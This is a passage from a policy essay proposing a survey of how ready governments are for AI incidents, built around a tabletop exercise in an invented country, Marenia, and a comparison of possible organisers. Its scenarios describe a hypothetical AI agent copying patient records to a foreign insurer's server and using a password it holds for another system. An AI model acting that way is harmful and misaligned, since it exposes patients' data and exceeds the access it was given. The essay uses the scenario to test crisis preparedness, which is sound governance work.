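Each scenario should have a second stage, as RAND's exercises did. For example, the agent might turn out to have a password for another ministry, or the thief might put the stolen weights online for anyone to download. A second developer might also report the same near miss, which would test whether anyone connects the two reports. The organisers could also ask who decides that an incident has become an international emergency and who speaks to the public. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on an online forum, raises both questions.

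The choice of scenarios affects what a survey can find. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 American planning scenarios behind an official list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list. The three scenarios above have a similar weakness. They all involve computer security, so they would not reveal whether a health regulator has a plan for a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses. Adding a fourth scenario that changes each year would help. It could draw on work such as *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which warns that failures of advanced models could spread across essential services.

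Changing the details each year would also make the survey harder to game. Governments could still prepare for the published scenarios, but this is less of a problem than passing a law to raise a score, because the officials still get practice in responding. Governments could also cheat by putting their best people on duty on the day of the survey. Organisers can reduce this risk by agreeing on a period of several weeks with a senior official and choosing the day themselves.

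### A country that passes on paper

Marenia is an invented country of 12 million people. It has no frontier developer, but it has a large data centre that rents computing power to foreign companies.

Marenia does well on the legal part. Its AI law requires companies to report serious incidents to the Digital Authority within 72 hours or face a fine. The authority can order a company established in Marenia to suspend an AI system, and it must cooperate with foreign regulators. The national emergency plan names it the lead agency for AI incidents.

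The Digital Authority has a phone line staffed at all hours, and it supplies a record of a successful test in March. But the questionnaire also turns up some problems. The authority believes that the national cyber team leads on break-ins, while the cyber team believes that the authority leads on anything involving AI. The authority has never used its power to suspend a system, and it has never called any of the foreign contacts on its 2024 list.

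The organisers begin the first scenario at 2 p.m. on a Sunday. An engineer at the health ministry reports that an AI agent is copying patient records to a server belonging to a travel insurer in country A.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.06 p.m. | The Digital Authority's duty officer takes the engineer's call |
| 4.10 p.m. | The authority and the cyber team agree that the cyber team will lead |
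| 4.30 p.m. | The ministry takes its database offline |
| 5.00 p.m. | The organisers reveal that the agent has a password for the hospital booking system and is using it |
| 5.45 p.m. | The authority's lawyer finds that it can't issue a suspension order, because the insurer has no office in Marenia |
| 6.15 p.m. | The number for the regulator in country A turns out to be out of service |
| 9.20 a.m. Monday | An official reaches the regulator in country A through its press office |

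More than 19 hours after the first call, nobody has stopped the agent. The officials don't know which developer's model the insurer uses. Since only a few companies develop the most capable models, the officials could call each one and ask it to check, but they don't have an emergency number for any.

Marenia does better in the other scenario that tests its power to order a halt. The stolen model is running in Marenia's own data centre, which a Marenian company owns, and the authority gets the copy shut down within an hour. No developer is based in Marenia, so the organisers adapt the near-miss scenario and ask whether a foreign developer would have to warn Marenia if its model nearly broke into a Marenian hospital. No Marenian law requires a warning, and nobody at the authority would expect one.

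A more detailed codebook would have revealed the limit on the suspension power, and the organisers should revise theirs after finding cases like this. But it could not have revealed the dead phone number or the two hours of argument about who was in charge.

### Reporting the result without a score

The result for the first scenario fits in a small table:

| Task | Law or plan | Agencies' answers | Exercise |
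|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a report | Yes: 72 hours, with a fine | Line open at all hours, tested in March | Answered in six minutes |
| Decide who leads | Yes: Digital Authority | Two agencies name each other | Agreed after about two hours |
| Stop the agent | Yes, but only for companies established in Marenia | Power never used | No halt |
| Reach the foreign regulator | Yes: duty to cooperate | List from 2024, untested | Reached the next morning |

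A score that gave one point for each satisfactory cell would give Marenia four points for its laws, one for its agencies' answers and one for the exercise, or 6 out of 12. A second country with no relevant laws, but with three satisfactory answers and three successes in the exercise, would also get 6, yet it would probably handle the incident better. Marenia needs a working phone list and a rehearsal, while the second country should put its arrangements into law before its experienced staff leave.

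The organisers should therefore publish the table for each country, the date and evidence for every answer, and a short list of fixes. Marenia's list might include three that require no new law: deciding who leads the response to break-ins, calling every foreign contact twice a year, and getting emergency phone numbers from the leading developers.

For groups of countries, the report should count each task separately. In an invented example, 28 of 40 countries have a law allowing an authority to order a halt, 15 can name the person who would sign the order, and six obtained a halt in the exercise. If only 20 countries took part in the exercise, the last figure should be six of 20, with the other 20 marked as untested, because countries that volunteer may well be better prepared than those that refuse.

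Reports should also separate faults that would recur in a real incident, such as the limit in Marenia's law or the dead phone number, from delays that might be bad luck, such as a slow duty officer.

### Who could run it

The OECD is a natural candidate to run the questionnaire. Its definitions of AI incidents are widely used, it published a common framework for reporting them in 2025, and it regularly sends governments questionnaires. Its main limitation is that China isn't a member. Members may also resist publishing results that embarrass them.

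The United Nations could reach most of the countries that nobody has surveyed. Chatham House suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and a list of tested national contacts would be a sensible start. Governments could discuss the survey's results at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN first held in July 2026. However, the UN has little access to developers, and agreement among so many states would take time.

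Chatham House also suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The board has surveyed cyber incident reporting and could add questions for financial regulators, but it could not cover hospitals or ministries. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026, could also host a survey, but it is probably too new to run one soon.

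Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, offers the clearest deadline for a survey. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that Britain would seek global standards for the transparency and access needed "to increase our preparedness", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He pointed to the small working groups that the G20 formed in the 2008 financial crisis to agree on principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

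The plan is now called the Manchester Compact. One of the four aims in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain is offering its expertise to other countries. IBTimes UK reports that the Manchester summit will be on 27–28 November 2027.

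The statement does not mention a survey of national readiness, but the plan would benefit from one. Developers' promises to report quickly will achieve little if the receiving government checks its inbox only once a day. A working group could test contacts in the countries that agree to take part and bring the results to Manchester.

Politics may limit which countries a survey can cover. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the compact will take and that Britain will need American and Chinese support. A senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. A survey could start with such a coalition, but it would probably miss some of the countries that matter most for controlling developers.

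Britain's access to companies also depends on their cooperation. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Developers have fewer commercial reasons to refuse a readiness survey than to withhold a model, because the survey needs only a phone number, someone to answer it and an honest account of what the company would do next.

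| Organiser | Access to governments | Access to developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Good among its members | Limited | China is not a member |
| United Nations | Nearly worldwide | Little | Slow agreement among states |
| G20 under Britain | Large economies, including the United States and China | Voluntary, through the AI Security Institute | Needs political support within a year |
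| Independent researchers | By invitation | By invitation | No official authority |

Independent researchers should probably do the coding and grading, because they don't have to protect a government's reputation. They can read laws without permission, but they need an official body to get them access to the scenario sessions, as RAND Europe had for its exercises.

A first round in eight or ten countries looks feasible before the Manchester summit. With five researchers, Schwab and colleagues collected and coded the laws of twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. The exercises would take longer to arrange, because each one needs a senior official who agrees to let outsiders test who answers the phone.
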